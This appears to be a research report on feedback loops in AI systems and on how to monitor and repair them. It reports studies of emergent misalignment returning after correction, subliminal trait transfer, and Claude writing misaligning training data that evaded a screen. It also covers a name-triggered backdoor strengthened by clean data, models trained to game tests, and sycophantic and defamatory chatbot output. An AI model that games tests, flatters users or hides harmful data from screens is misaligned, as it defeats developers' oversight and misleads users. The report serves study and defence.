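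Further training to correct a bad habit can fail in the same way. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. The experimenters tried three remedies: mixing in harmless examples, further training on helpful and harmless answers, and inoculation prompting, where the training instructions explicitly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model will associate it with the request and behave well otherwise.

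All three remedies stopped the misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt resembled the original training examples. A team that tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the correction had worked.

#### False statements about real people

When a chatbot makes false claims about someone, that person may have a legal right to a correction that the developer does not know how to make. Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

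The Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI under these rules on 29 April 2024. According to LexisNexis' *noyb lodges EU GDPR complaint with Austrian DSB against OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI conceded that it could not fix inaccurate details that ChatGPT produced. It also could not say where the information came from or what ChatGPT stored about particular people. The company replied that factual accuracy in large language models was still an area of active research.

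A task force of EU data protection authorities considered whether warning users about possible errors was enough. It found OpenAI's measures helpful for transparency but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

A second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway on 20 March 2025, concerns a man whom ChatGPT falsely accused of murdering two of his children and trying to murder the third. The group asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that OpenAI had since updated the model so that it no longer made this claim, but that noyb feared the false information might still be in the training data.

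When ChatGPT falsely accuses someone of a crime, the accusation may never have been in its training data. A language model can combine a real person's name with a crime it learned about from other texts, so there is no false document to delete. The accusation could still enter later training data if somebody published ChatGPT's answer or if OpenAI trained on the conversation. Blocking the answer protects the person from that particular statement, but doesn't stop the model from inventing another.

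It is also uncertain when the law treats a made-up statement like this as personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argue that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The answer about the Norwegian man reads more like fact, since it used his full name and included details that resembled his real life.

Regulators have not settled either complaint, as far as noyb's records show. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that the first case did not fall under its jurisdiction alone. The Data Protection Commission in Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU establishment, passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. It was still pending in late 2025, about 19 months after filing. Ireland has also taken the lead on the Norwegian complaint, which noyb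 still listed as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing.

Four Canadian regulators found on 6 May 2026 that OpenAI had violated federal and provincial privacy laws in developing and releasing ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026). Accuracy was one of the seven issues they examined. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* lists steps that OpenAI was to take within six months, including better explaining how users can challenge the accuracy of ChatGPT's information. This may help people report an error, but it does not give OpenAI a way to remove the error from a model.

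### Filters miss the harmful part

A filter removes data with a recognisable feature, such as a forbidden word or an offensive topic, so it fails if the harm comes from something else in the data. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for an animal, such as owls, and had it write unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. They then filtered out any reference to the animal and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists, and the student developed the same preference.

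The proposed explanation is that the two models had the same internal numbers before the teacher acquired its preference, so training the student to write lists like the teacher's pushes its numbers towards the teacher's. Those numbers also affect what the student writes about animals, so its answers about them shift too. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random numbers, which suggested that developers could avoid the problem by using an unrelated teacher.

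Tang, Anand and Paulo found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that an unrelated teacher reduces the transfer but does not always prevent it. They trained thousands of small student models under different settings and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how often a student favoured its teacher's preferred animal more than every control student did, and by how much when it did.

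| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median increase in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting numbers, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting numbers and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the preference by replacing every number in the teacher's lists with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, and in the OLMo models 5% to 36%. Part of the signal can therefore lie in slight differences in how often certain numbers appear across thousands of lists, which a reviewer checking the lists one at a time could not see.

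Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models paraphrased existing texts, and strict checks removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training on paraphrases of unrelated texts raised student models' preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points, and the increase was 18 points even when the texts explicitly contradicted that preference. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer in models that process images, and the effect grew stronger with more of the teacher's data.

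Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, but the conditions for strong transfer are common in feedback loops. Developers often build a new version of a model from the same base model as the previous version and fine-tune it on the previous version's answers. When OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data, the remaining answers could in principle still have carried the preference for goblins, but nobody has tested whether they did.

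People or models can also design harmful data to get past a filter. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but pass a screen similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the screen and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

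This was a deliberately one-sided test of a single defence, and Anthropic never released the resulting models. In an ordinary feedback loop, nobody is trying to defeat the filter. But developers who repeatedly revise a dataset until it passes the same filter may unintentionally select for data that the filter wrongly passes, much as a chatbot can learn to exploit errors in a reward model.

### Corrections that do new damage

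A filter that removes too much can be as harmful as one that removes too little. Suppose a developer has a million documents, of which 100,000 are synthetic, and a filter that catches 80% of the synthetic ones. What it does to the human documents depends on how often it wrongly flags them:

| Human documents wrongly flagged | Synthetic documents removed | Human documents removed | Human share of everything removed |
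|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 80,000 | 39,600 | 33% |
| 21.1% | 80,000 | 189,900 | 70% |

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that looks for statistical signs of AI writing, such as a narrow vocabulary. With a simple method of setting the threshold, the filter wrongly flagged 21.1% of clean encyclopaedic, legal and clinical documents, against a target of 5%. A more careful method, which used a separate set of clean documents, reduced this to 4.4%. Under the simple method, the filter flagged none of the clean news articles, so a developer who removed the flagged documents would have lost some legal and medical text but kept the news. The test used only 30 documents of each kind in each of three runs, and most were generated from templates.

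Myakala and colleagues also tested what happens to a model when developers remove too much data. They hid eight invented facts in a collection that was 70% synthetic, removed the most suspicious parts and fine-tuned a small model on what was left. The model's recall of the facts was the same whether they removed nothing or up to 60% of the collection. When they removed 75%, recall fell from 100% to 75% in one version of the test and from 87.5% to 62.5% in the other, because they had removed some of the facts too.

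The synthetic text had not impaired recall, so filtering could only do harm in this experiment. This is partly a flaw in the design, because the collection was so small that the model could memorise it. The experiment is good evidence that excessive filtering loses content, but it can't show how much the right amount would help.

#### When clean data strengthen bad data

Adding good data is usually safer than deleting suspicious data, and in many model-collapse experiments it prevented most of the damage. Clarke and colleagues found an exception. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German.

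The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The clean lists had helped create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training was not the cause.

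Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data resolve an ambiguity. Every example in the first dataset combines a number task with the name Michael, so the hidden German influence could go with either. The model mostly associates it with the number task, which has no visible effect in ordinary conversation. In the clean lists, other users' number tasks lack this influence, leaving only the name to predict it.

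They express this in a simple statistical model. Suppose there are n_p bad examples and n_c clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the bad ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The share of the teacher's trait that the student shows in response to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, and 5,000 bad examples, the formula gives these results:

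| Clean examples added | Same kind of task (q = 1) | Loosely similar (q = 0.1) | Unrelated (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 69% | 3% |

The experiments broadly followed this pattern. The German disappeared when general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists. Removing the names from every example also eliminated it in all nine settings the researchers tried.

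Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect with a more worrying trait when they fine-tuned the model on examples of gaming a test, paired with an instruction that asked for this. After training on those examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions under that instruction were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the data consisted of such examples and the rest was clean answers, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, it stayed at 4.5%. A developer who tested the effect of the bad examples alone could therefore conclude that they were almost harmless, and testing the final model under normal instructions would not reveal the problem either.

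It is unclear how far this applies to commercial systems. The study tested two small language models (about 4 and 8 billion parameters) and a simple handwritten-digit classifier. The researchers created the bad data themselves, mostly with the same trigger, and did not test larger models or training from scratch. They also cite studies in which clean data weakened a harmful influence or made no difference. In one experiment on subliminal learning, drawing a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost stopped the bias from transferring.

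Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify where data came from, such as special templates, before mixing data from several sources. They have not yet tested this as a defence. Developers who remove these features without keeping a separate record would also find it harder to trace an error to its source.

### A correction that worked

For a study of EU law, Gracia wrote 59 questions whose answers depended on a serious correction and put them to five language models without giving them any documents. In 57% of the answers, the models gave neither the original, erroneous version nor the corrected one. Of the remaining answers, 45% gave the erroneous version. Only one of the 295 answers stated that the model did not know. The study also includes a simple correction that did work.

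Gracia then showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. They picked the corrected version 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and the four larger models usually picked whichever passage came second. When each passage also had its date and a label identifying it as the original or the corrigendum, those four models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, while the smallest, Mistral 7B, did so only 65% of the time.

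The labels worked because they gave the models the only information they lacked, which version was valid, when they needed it. Nobody had to find every copy of the error, change the models' internal numbers or recognise a mistake from its wording. The law's original text also remained available to anyone who wanted it.

This test was easy because the prompt identified which passage was the correction. A chatbot answering a real question would first have to find both the law and its corrigendum. The publisher of internet standards, the main database of retractions and the EU already provide information about corrections in a form that software can read, so dataset builders could attach similar labels to their documents. Gracia did not test whether a model would learn the right version from labels in its training data.

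## What kinds of monitoring can detect a loop?

To identify a feedback loop, monitoring must show that the system itself caused a change in its inputs or outputs. Some monitoring shows only that a change occurred. If a lender's applicants become younger over a year, its own decisions may have driven older people away, or a rival may have started advertising to them. The lender's records look the same in both cases. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that ordinary drift detectors do not distinguish between these two explanations.

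Tests for change are still worth running because they take little effort and help a team decide where to look. But to establish cause, a team usually has to vary the system's output at random and see what follows.

### Distribution tests

A bank may have to wait a year or more to learn whether its borrowers default. In the meantime, it can check whether its customers still resemble the ones it used to build its model. The usual measure is the population stability index. The bank sorts customers into bins, such as income bands, and adds up this quantity over all the bins:

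(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index is 0 if the shares have not changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the customary thresholds, under which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

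These thresholds are lenient. If a bank's customers go from 50% men and 50% women to 60% and 40%, the index is

0.10 × ln(0.60 / 0.50) − 0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04

A ten-point shift therefore passes unnoticed, and the split has to reach about 66/34 before the index exceeds 0.1. Changes in small groups hardly affect the index. If a group shrinks from 2% of customers to 1%, the index is only 0.007, even though a sampling loop may have driven away half of the group. But if the group disappears, the index becomes infinite.

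Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because in a large enough sample they flag almost any difference. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test finds the change significant. The review recommends looking at the size of a change instead. One measure it discusses is the largest relative change in any bin, which is 20% for the shift to 60/40 and 50% for the group that halved. This measure catches the shrinking group but gives more false alarms when there are many small bins.

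Even a perfect test of the inputs would miss some loops. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) shows that accuracy can fall while the distribution of inputs stays the same. This can happen in an outcome loop, where the same kinds of people apply for loans but higher interest rates make more of them default.

### Reference sets

A reference set is a fixed collection of independently checked cases that never enters training. The photo-tagging company's test data gradually filled up with machine-made tags. If the company had kept testing on 1,000 photos that people tagged before launch, it would have seen accuracy fall from 80% to 70%, a drop far larger than the margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

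Alenezi describes curated "golden sets" with a threshold for each of several measures, such as accuracy, calibration and the gap between groups. A new version goes into use only if it meets every threshold. Checking more than accuracy matters in a loop because bias can grow while accuracy improves, as happened when Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly retrained image classifiers on a mixture of human and machine labels.

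Keeping every model version's answers to the reference cases also helps. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) show in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that a risk score retrained on patients it has already influenced may end up predicting its own effect, or may alternate indefinitely between two values. If the predicted risk for the same reference patients alternately rises and falls from one update to the next, the hospital probably has a self-defeating loop.

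A reference set does not reveal changes in people or outcomes, because its cases and answers stay the same. It also becomes outdated as the world changes. Alenezi's framework updates the evaluation data, but a team that replaces its reference set loses the fixed comparison. Running the old and new sets side by side for a few model versions avoids a gap in the record.

### Sequential tests

A team that tests every day at the usual 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents a sequential test, which stays reliable however often the team looks at the results.

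The test works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new case that the data have changed. The odds are fair, so if nothing has changed, it gains nothing on average, and the chance that its money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, no matter how long it keeps betting. If the alarm is set to go off at 20 units, that is also the limit on the risk of ever having a false alarm.

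Farran compared this sequential test with seven standard detectors on 10,000 simulated streams of data, each with 2,500 stable cases followed by 2,500 changed ones. The sequential test gave a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams. Four of the standard detectors, run with their default settings, did so in more than 89%. ADWIN, the best standard detector, beat the sequential test. It gave false alarms in 0.9% of streams and took an average of 27 cases to detect a sudden change, compared with 77 for the sequential test. But ADWIN has no guarantee for longer streams.

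Slow loops are difficult to detect with Farran's test. When a change began in one part of the data and spread, the test took an average of 1,919 cases to detect it. The test ranks each new case against all the earlier ones, so changed cases gradually become part of the comparison and the signal fades. The test may also miss an outcome loop, because it monitors whether the relation between predicted probabilities and outcomes changes, and in such a loop that relation may stay the same.

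Other sequential tests target only harmful changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes one that raises an alarm when average error exceeds its normal level by too much. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) considers the distinction between harmful and harmless shifts important because harmless ones should not trigger costly interventions.

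### Breakdown by group and product setting

A large change in one part of a product can barely affect the overall figures. For example, an optional chatbot personality might produce 2.5% of all responses, while a certain phrase appears in 0.1% of responses under every personality. If the phrase becomes ten times as common under the optional personality, its overall rate rises only to about 0.12%. A team that measures each personality separately will see the tenfold rise and know where to look for the cause.

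Breaking the data down by user group can reveal a sampling loop if the team tracks both the number of users and the error rate in each group. For the voice assistant whose average error fell as people with accents gave up on it, this breakdown would have shown that group shrinking while its error rate rose. Small groups still produce many false alarms, so Ferrara uses one statistical test for large groups and another for small ones, and identifies where there are too few cases to draw any conclusion.

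### Holdouts and random variation

After finding a change, a team can use a holdout to test whether the system caused it. A holdout is a randomly chosen share of cases or users that the team keeps free of the system's influence. Because the choice is random, any later difference between the holdout and everyone else that is larger than chance would produce must come from the system.

A bank's predicted default rate of 10% may match its records only because its own interest rates cause half of the defaults. The bank can detect this by charging a random group of borrowers no extra interest, because only 5% of them will default. About 430 borrowers in each group are enough to establish a difference this large.

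Smaller effects require far more cases. The usual error levels allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real difference. To distinguish two rates p₁ and p₂ at those levels, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Rate in the holdout | Rate among everyone else | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 15% | 700 |
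| 10% | 11% | 15,000 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 58,000 |

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives a different formula for the minimum sample size, which requires about 7,200 cases per group to tell 10% from 11%. The formula leaves out the chance of missing a real effect, and a test with 7,200 cases per group would miss this difference about half the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl's method assigns predictions at random while a team is still collecting its first data, so it can detect an outcome loop before any model is deployed. They tested it mostly on datasets to which they had added simulated effects.

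#### Randomised exploration

In randomised exploration, the system makes a small share of its decisions at random. This is the most direct way to find a model loop, in which a system never learns about the cases it rejects. For example, a bank whose model wrongly puts taxi drivers' risk of default at 15% could lend to 250 randomly chosen drivers. If their true risk is 5%, about 12 will default instead of the 37 or 38 that the model predicts. A music service could give a few places on each page to randomly chosen songs. If a song gets many clicks in those places but seldom appears in the regular recommendations, the service has probably been recommending it too rarely.

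Some teams cannot switch a system off for anyone, because other software depends on it. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed a gentler method for a classifier in a search engine. Today's predictions almost always resemble tomorrow's, loop or no loop, so a correlation between them proves nothing. The engineers therefore add a little random noise to each prediction and check whether the noise affects the next round:

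feedback = covariance(next prediction, noise) / variance(noise)

A result of 0.3 means that raising a prediction by one unit raises the next prediction by 0.3, which is the loop gain for one trip around the loop. Nothing else in the world depends on the noise, so if later predictions depend on it, the system is influencing itself. Engineers don't need to know the route this influence takes, so the method suits hidden loops between several systems.

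Adding more noise to live predictions makes the measurement of feedback more precise but the predictions worse, as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) explains. With 50,000 predictions and noise a fifth as large as their natural variation, the feedback estimate has a margin of error of about 0.04. Halving the noise doubles that margin. The method also misses any effect that shifts all predictions equally.

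Wager and colleagues tested the method by adding artificial feedback to real search logs, and it recovered the shape of that feedback fairly well. This shows that the method can work at realistic scale, though they did not use it to find an unknown loop.

Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a related test for streams of cases such as emails or transactions. It replaces some of the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, reverses the pattern at regular intervals and checks whether cases of a certain kind become more common whenever the pattern favours them. In simulations, the test detected loops more reliably when the intervals were longer. In up to 20% of runs, it also detected loops that did not exist.

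#### Retraining with and without the system's output

To detect a loop that runs through training data, a team can train two versions of the next model, one on all the new data and the other on the same amount of data without anything the system produced or influenced. The team then tests both on the reference set. If the first version calls 70% of ambiguous photos "nurse" and the second 67%, one round of the loop has added three percentage points. Repeating the comparison at each update shows whether the gap is growing.

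Training involves some randomness, so the team needs to train several models of each kind to know whether a three-point gap is real. Teams can afford this for a credit model but not for a large language model, although developers can run the comparison on a small language model. The comparison also requires records of which data came from the system.

*FeedbackLogs* (2023), a proposal for recording feedback and the changes made in response, recommends making one update at a time where possible, so that a team can isolate each one's effect. OpenAI combined several changes in the update that made its model more flattering, and afterwards could say only that each might have contributed to the flattery.

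### When withholding a system is unethical

Keeping a holdout means denying some people a tool that may help them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares two medical examples. A Scottish score called SPARRA estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission over the next year. Family doctors treat it as one consideration among many, so a patient without a score is unlikely to come to immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff every 15 minutes about patients who may be developing sepsis, and a missed warning could be fatal. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout defensible for SPARRA but call one for the sepsis alerts a "gross violation" of research ethics, even with consent.

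Going without a holdout can also harm patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases. If a hospital retrains the score on the resulting records, the new score will underestimate the risk for similar women. A holdout confines the harm to the women in it, who still receive ordinary care, whereas a misleading score puts every later patient at risk. The argument depends on the score being useful and on the hospital needing to update it.

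Some alternatives expose fewer people to harm, but each has a weakness:

- **Volunteers** can agree to go without the score. They seldom resemble other patients, so the comparison may be biased.
- **Whole clinics or regions**, chosen at random, can go without it. Patients in the same place then get equal treatment, but care differs from place to place, and a few clinics may not represent the rest.
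- **A staggered launch** introduces the tool at different sites in random order, and the sites still waiting serve as the comparison. Researchers in Wales evaluated an admissions score in this way. It works only while the tool is new.
- **A comparison around the threshold** uses patients whose scores fall just above and just below the level at which treatment starts. They are nearly alike, but only those above the line receive the treatment.

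Comparing patients just above and just below the threshold withholds no treatment they would otherwise have had, but this is harder when a model keeps learning, because earlier patients' results affect later patients' scores. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, solve this by calculating what each patient would have scored under earlier versions of the model. In one simulation with 3,000 patients, they estimated that a referral raised attendance at a prevention programme by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure was 24.7. The method measures the effect only for patients near the threshold, and it assumes that the score alone decides who gets treatment, so it would be undermined if doctors often overruled the score.

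Statisticians can also estimate a system's effect from existing records. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) develops this approach for cases where a trial would be impractical or unethical. It requires knowing which treatments the score prompted, which Chislett and colleagues note is rarely recorded in British health records. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against the shortcut of using patients who had a score but received no treatment.

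### Monitoring language models

A chatbot has no single outcome to track, such as a loan default, and a loop may amplify a habit that nobody thought to measure. Developers therefore have to compare many features of its output.

#### Phrases and behaviours across versions

The basic method is to give every version of a model the same prompts and compare the answers. If a word appears in one answer per 1,000 and its use then rises by 175%, as "goblin" did after GPT-5.1's launch, a team that already suspects the word needs roughly 10,000 answers from each version to detect the rise. If the team doesn't know which word to look for, it needs only about four times as many, or 40,000, to screen 50,000 words at once while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

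Behaviours such as flattery are harder to count, because a person or another model has to judge each answer. Tests that use fixed prompts can also miss behaviour aimed at particular users, as standard sycophancy tests did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

#### Audits of reward signals

A reward audit checks the score for bias, either before or after training spreads it. The team collects pairs of answers to the same task, one with a certain trait and one without, and counts how often the answer with the trait scores higher. OpenAI traced the goblins to the Nerdy reward this way. In a stricter version, the team edits a single answer so that only the trait differs, which rules out the possibility that playful answers scored higher because they were better in other respects.

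Teams can also compare two separately trained reward models. When Meta did this for version 12 of its chatbot characters, disagreement between the models pointed to errors in one of them. Audits of reward models do not catch habits that spread by other routes, as emojis did in Meta's characters.

#### Provenance logs

A provenance log links each output to what produced it. According to Alenezi, a team has to record the code, data, model, prompt and computing environment to reproduce a past answer. For training data, the log should state whether a person or a model wrote each example and, if a model, which version. If a chatbot searches the web, or agents share files, the log also needs to list what the model read before it answered. The log could then link Grok's answer about its surname to the web pages that carried the meme.

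Logs show the path an error could have taken, but not how much it mattered. For example, it is still unknown how much the creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data mattered. Logs also cover only a company's own records, so text from the open web usually has none.

#### AI-text detectors

Where there is no log, a detector can estimate how much of a collection is synthetic. If it flags a share f of the documents, wrongly flags a share a of human ones and catches a share b of synthetic ones, then

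true synthetic share = (f − a) / (b − a)

If a detector flags 10% of pages, wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches 80% of synthetic ones, about 11% of the pages are synthetic. This correction can give a good estimate for a whole collection even when many individual verdicts are wrong. But the detector may catch a smaller share of synthetic pages as newer models write more like people, and the estimate could then stay the same while the amount of synthetic text grows.

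The false-alarm rate also varies. For the filter by Myakala and colleagues, it was nearly five times as high under one method of setting the threshold as under another. The filter scores whole collections rather than single documents, using three features: the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much the predictability of the text differs between three small language models. The filter ranked collections by how contaminated they were almost as well when the text came from a family of models not used to develop it. All of these tests were small.

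#### Conversations and long-term users

Single answers do not reveal a loop that builds up over a conversation. To study whole conversations without having staff read them, companies can have a model label each one and report only totals. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations this way and found that the most common severe risk occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. At that rate, a labelling model that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations produces about ten false alarms for every real case. Somebody therefore has to check a sample by hand, which reduces privacy.

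To find out whether a chatbot changes its users, researchers have to follow the same people over time. In the strongest design, they measure people's beliefs or skills before they start using the chatbot, randomly assign them to different versions, and test them again weeks later without it. Detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, the size of the effect that biased dot estimates had in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, would require about 200 people per group. Detecting an effect half as large would require about 800 per group, all of whom would have to stay to the end.

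In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a four-week randomised trial with 981 ChatGPT users. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. The trial randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but not how much they used the chatbot, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also did not follow their conversations into the training of a later model, so it could not have detected a complete loop.

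#### What the companies report

In accounts from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI describes checks for verbal tics, a reward audit and a plan to test for sycophancy before each launch. Anthropic has compared risky conversations with users' ratings. Meta tests each version of its chatbot characters on live users and compares reward models. Google has checked whether a model's written reasoning matches the shortcuts in its solutions.

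The goblin investigation is the best evidence that any of these methods works, because mentions of the creatures dropped after OpenAI retired the personality that its analysis had identified, but the answer came too late for GPT-5.5. In their accounts, the companies do not report how often their checks miss a problem. They could measure this by planting a harmless habit in a test model and seeing whether the monitoring team finds it, much as Wager and colleagues planted feedback in their search logs.

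### Matching the measurement to the loop

The delays in this table are rough estimates because they depend on how often a team updates its system and how soon it learns the outcomes.

| Type of loop | Measurement most likely to reveal it | Typical delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling: people leave or join | Number of users and error rate in each group, compared with launch | Weeks to months | People who never tried the system |
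| Individual: the output changes people | Repeated tests of the same users, with random assignment | Months | Changes that happened before the first test |
| Feature: decisions change people's measurements | Random noise added to predictions | One update | Shifts that affect everyone equally |
| Outcome: decisions change results | Random holdout | Until outcomes are known, often years for loans | Effects too small for the size of the holdout |
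| Model: rejected cases leave no data | Randomised exploration | Until outcomes are known | Cases too dangerous to accept at random |
| Hidden: two systems influence each other | Noise added to one system, with measurements of the other | One update of the second system | Systems that belong to someone else |
| Synthetic training data | Retraining with and without the system's output | One training run | Synthetic text that nobody has identified |
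| Ratings and rewards | Reward audit, then counts of phrases and behaviours across versions | Days for the audit, one release for the counts | Behaviour aimed at a few users |
| Long conversations | Privacy-preserving analysis of whole conversations | Days to weeks | Influences outside the chat |
| Web search and shared files | Log of what the model read before each answer | Hours to days | Pages and files with no recorded origin |

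## How can a loop be broken and its damage repaired?

Once a team has found a loop, the order of repairs matters. If it cleans its training data while the faulty system is still adding to them, it will soon collect the same errors again. A sensible order is:

1. Stop the harm to users by restoring an earlier version or adding a temporary instruction. This comes first because finding the cause may take weeks.
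2. Cut the path by which the output returns, for example by pausing retraining or leaving user ratings out of the reward. Otherwise new errors arrive while the team is still looking for the old ones.
3. Find all the data and models that the error has reached, including reward models and test sets. Any that the team misses can bring the error back.
4. Repair the data, then the models. In the reverse order, the repaired model would learn the old errors again.
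5. Let the loop run for several rounds and check whether the error regrows.

In Xie and Hu's plan for model collapse, when variety or the number of rare cases falls too low, developers first reduce the share of synthetic data, then generate more varied output, then add human data, and finally roll back to the last stable version. That order suits a model in training, which has no users to harm, but a released chatbot that urges people to act on impulse needs to be rolled back before the other steps.

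OpenAI dealt with the flattering update in roughly the recommended order. It quickly changed the system prompt, then rolled back the update, which took longer partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The rollback could not stop a later update from bringing back the same flattery, so OpenAI also promised to change its training methods and add more safeguards for honesty.

In the goblin case, OpenAI cut the return paths through the reward and the training data too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. The search for affected models therefore has to include models still in training.

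### Correcting for what the system chose to show

If a system's choices have skewed its records, a team can often repair them by reweighting. Suppose a website shows each of its 1,000 users one of two items, chosen at random but with unequal chances. Item A goes to 900 users, of whom 90 click, and item B goes to 100 users, of whom 20 click. The raw counts favour A, but only because more people saw it. The correction is

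estimated clicks if everyone saw the item = recorded clicks / chance of being shown

This gives 90 / 0.9 = 100 for A and 20 / 0.1 = 200 for B. Each click on B counts ten times because each person who saw B stands for ten users.

Reweighting fails if some users had no chance of seeing the item. Suppose the site showed B only to its 100 keenest fans. Their 20 clicks can't show whether the other 900 users would like B, so the estimate of 200 has no basis. Similarly, a bank that has never lent to taxi drivers can't use reweighting to estimate whether they would repay.

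If the site kept no record of B's chance of being shown and an engineer guessed 20%, the estimate would fall to 100 and B would look no better than A. Very small chances make the estimate unreliable even when they are known. With 100 viewers, the estimate of 200 clicks has a margin of error of about 80. If only 10 people had seen B and 2 had clicked, the estimate would still be 200, but the margin would be about 250.

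Randomised exploration solves these problems for future data by giving every item a known chance of being shown. For example, a music service could set aside 2% of a million recommendations for 100 neglected songs, chosen at random each time. Each song would be shown to about 200 listeners, enough for a rough estimate of its appeal. If the random songs got half as many clicks as the usual recommendations, the service would lose 1% of its clicks. Exploration has to continue after the repair, or the system may again stop showing some songs.

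Exploration costs more in other fields. A bank pays for it in defaults, and a hospital cannot withhold urgent treatment at random.

Of the 24 studies of recommender systems that Stoecker and colleagues reviewed, 17 corrected the bias during training, for example by reweighting examples, and only two changed the data beforehand. The tests on live users mostly measured performance, such as clicks, rather than whether the bias had fallen.

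### A correction for police records

Ensign and colleagues applied the same idea to predictive policing. Their software ignores a larger share of the crimes police discover in districts they are more likely to visit. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B, it ignores 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B.

Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime and one patrol in ten discovers a crime. If 90 patrols go to A and 10 to B, officers make 9 discoveries in A and 1 in B. The correction keeps an average of 0.9 discoveries from each district, so the record no longer favours A. Dividing each district's discoveries by its share of patrols would also balance the record, at 10 each, without discarding any. Statisticians have used this kind of weighting since 1952 for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others.

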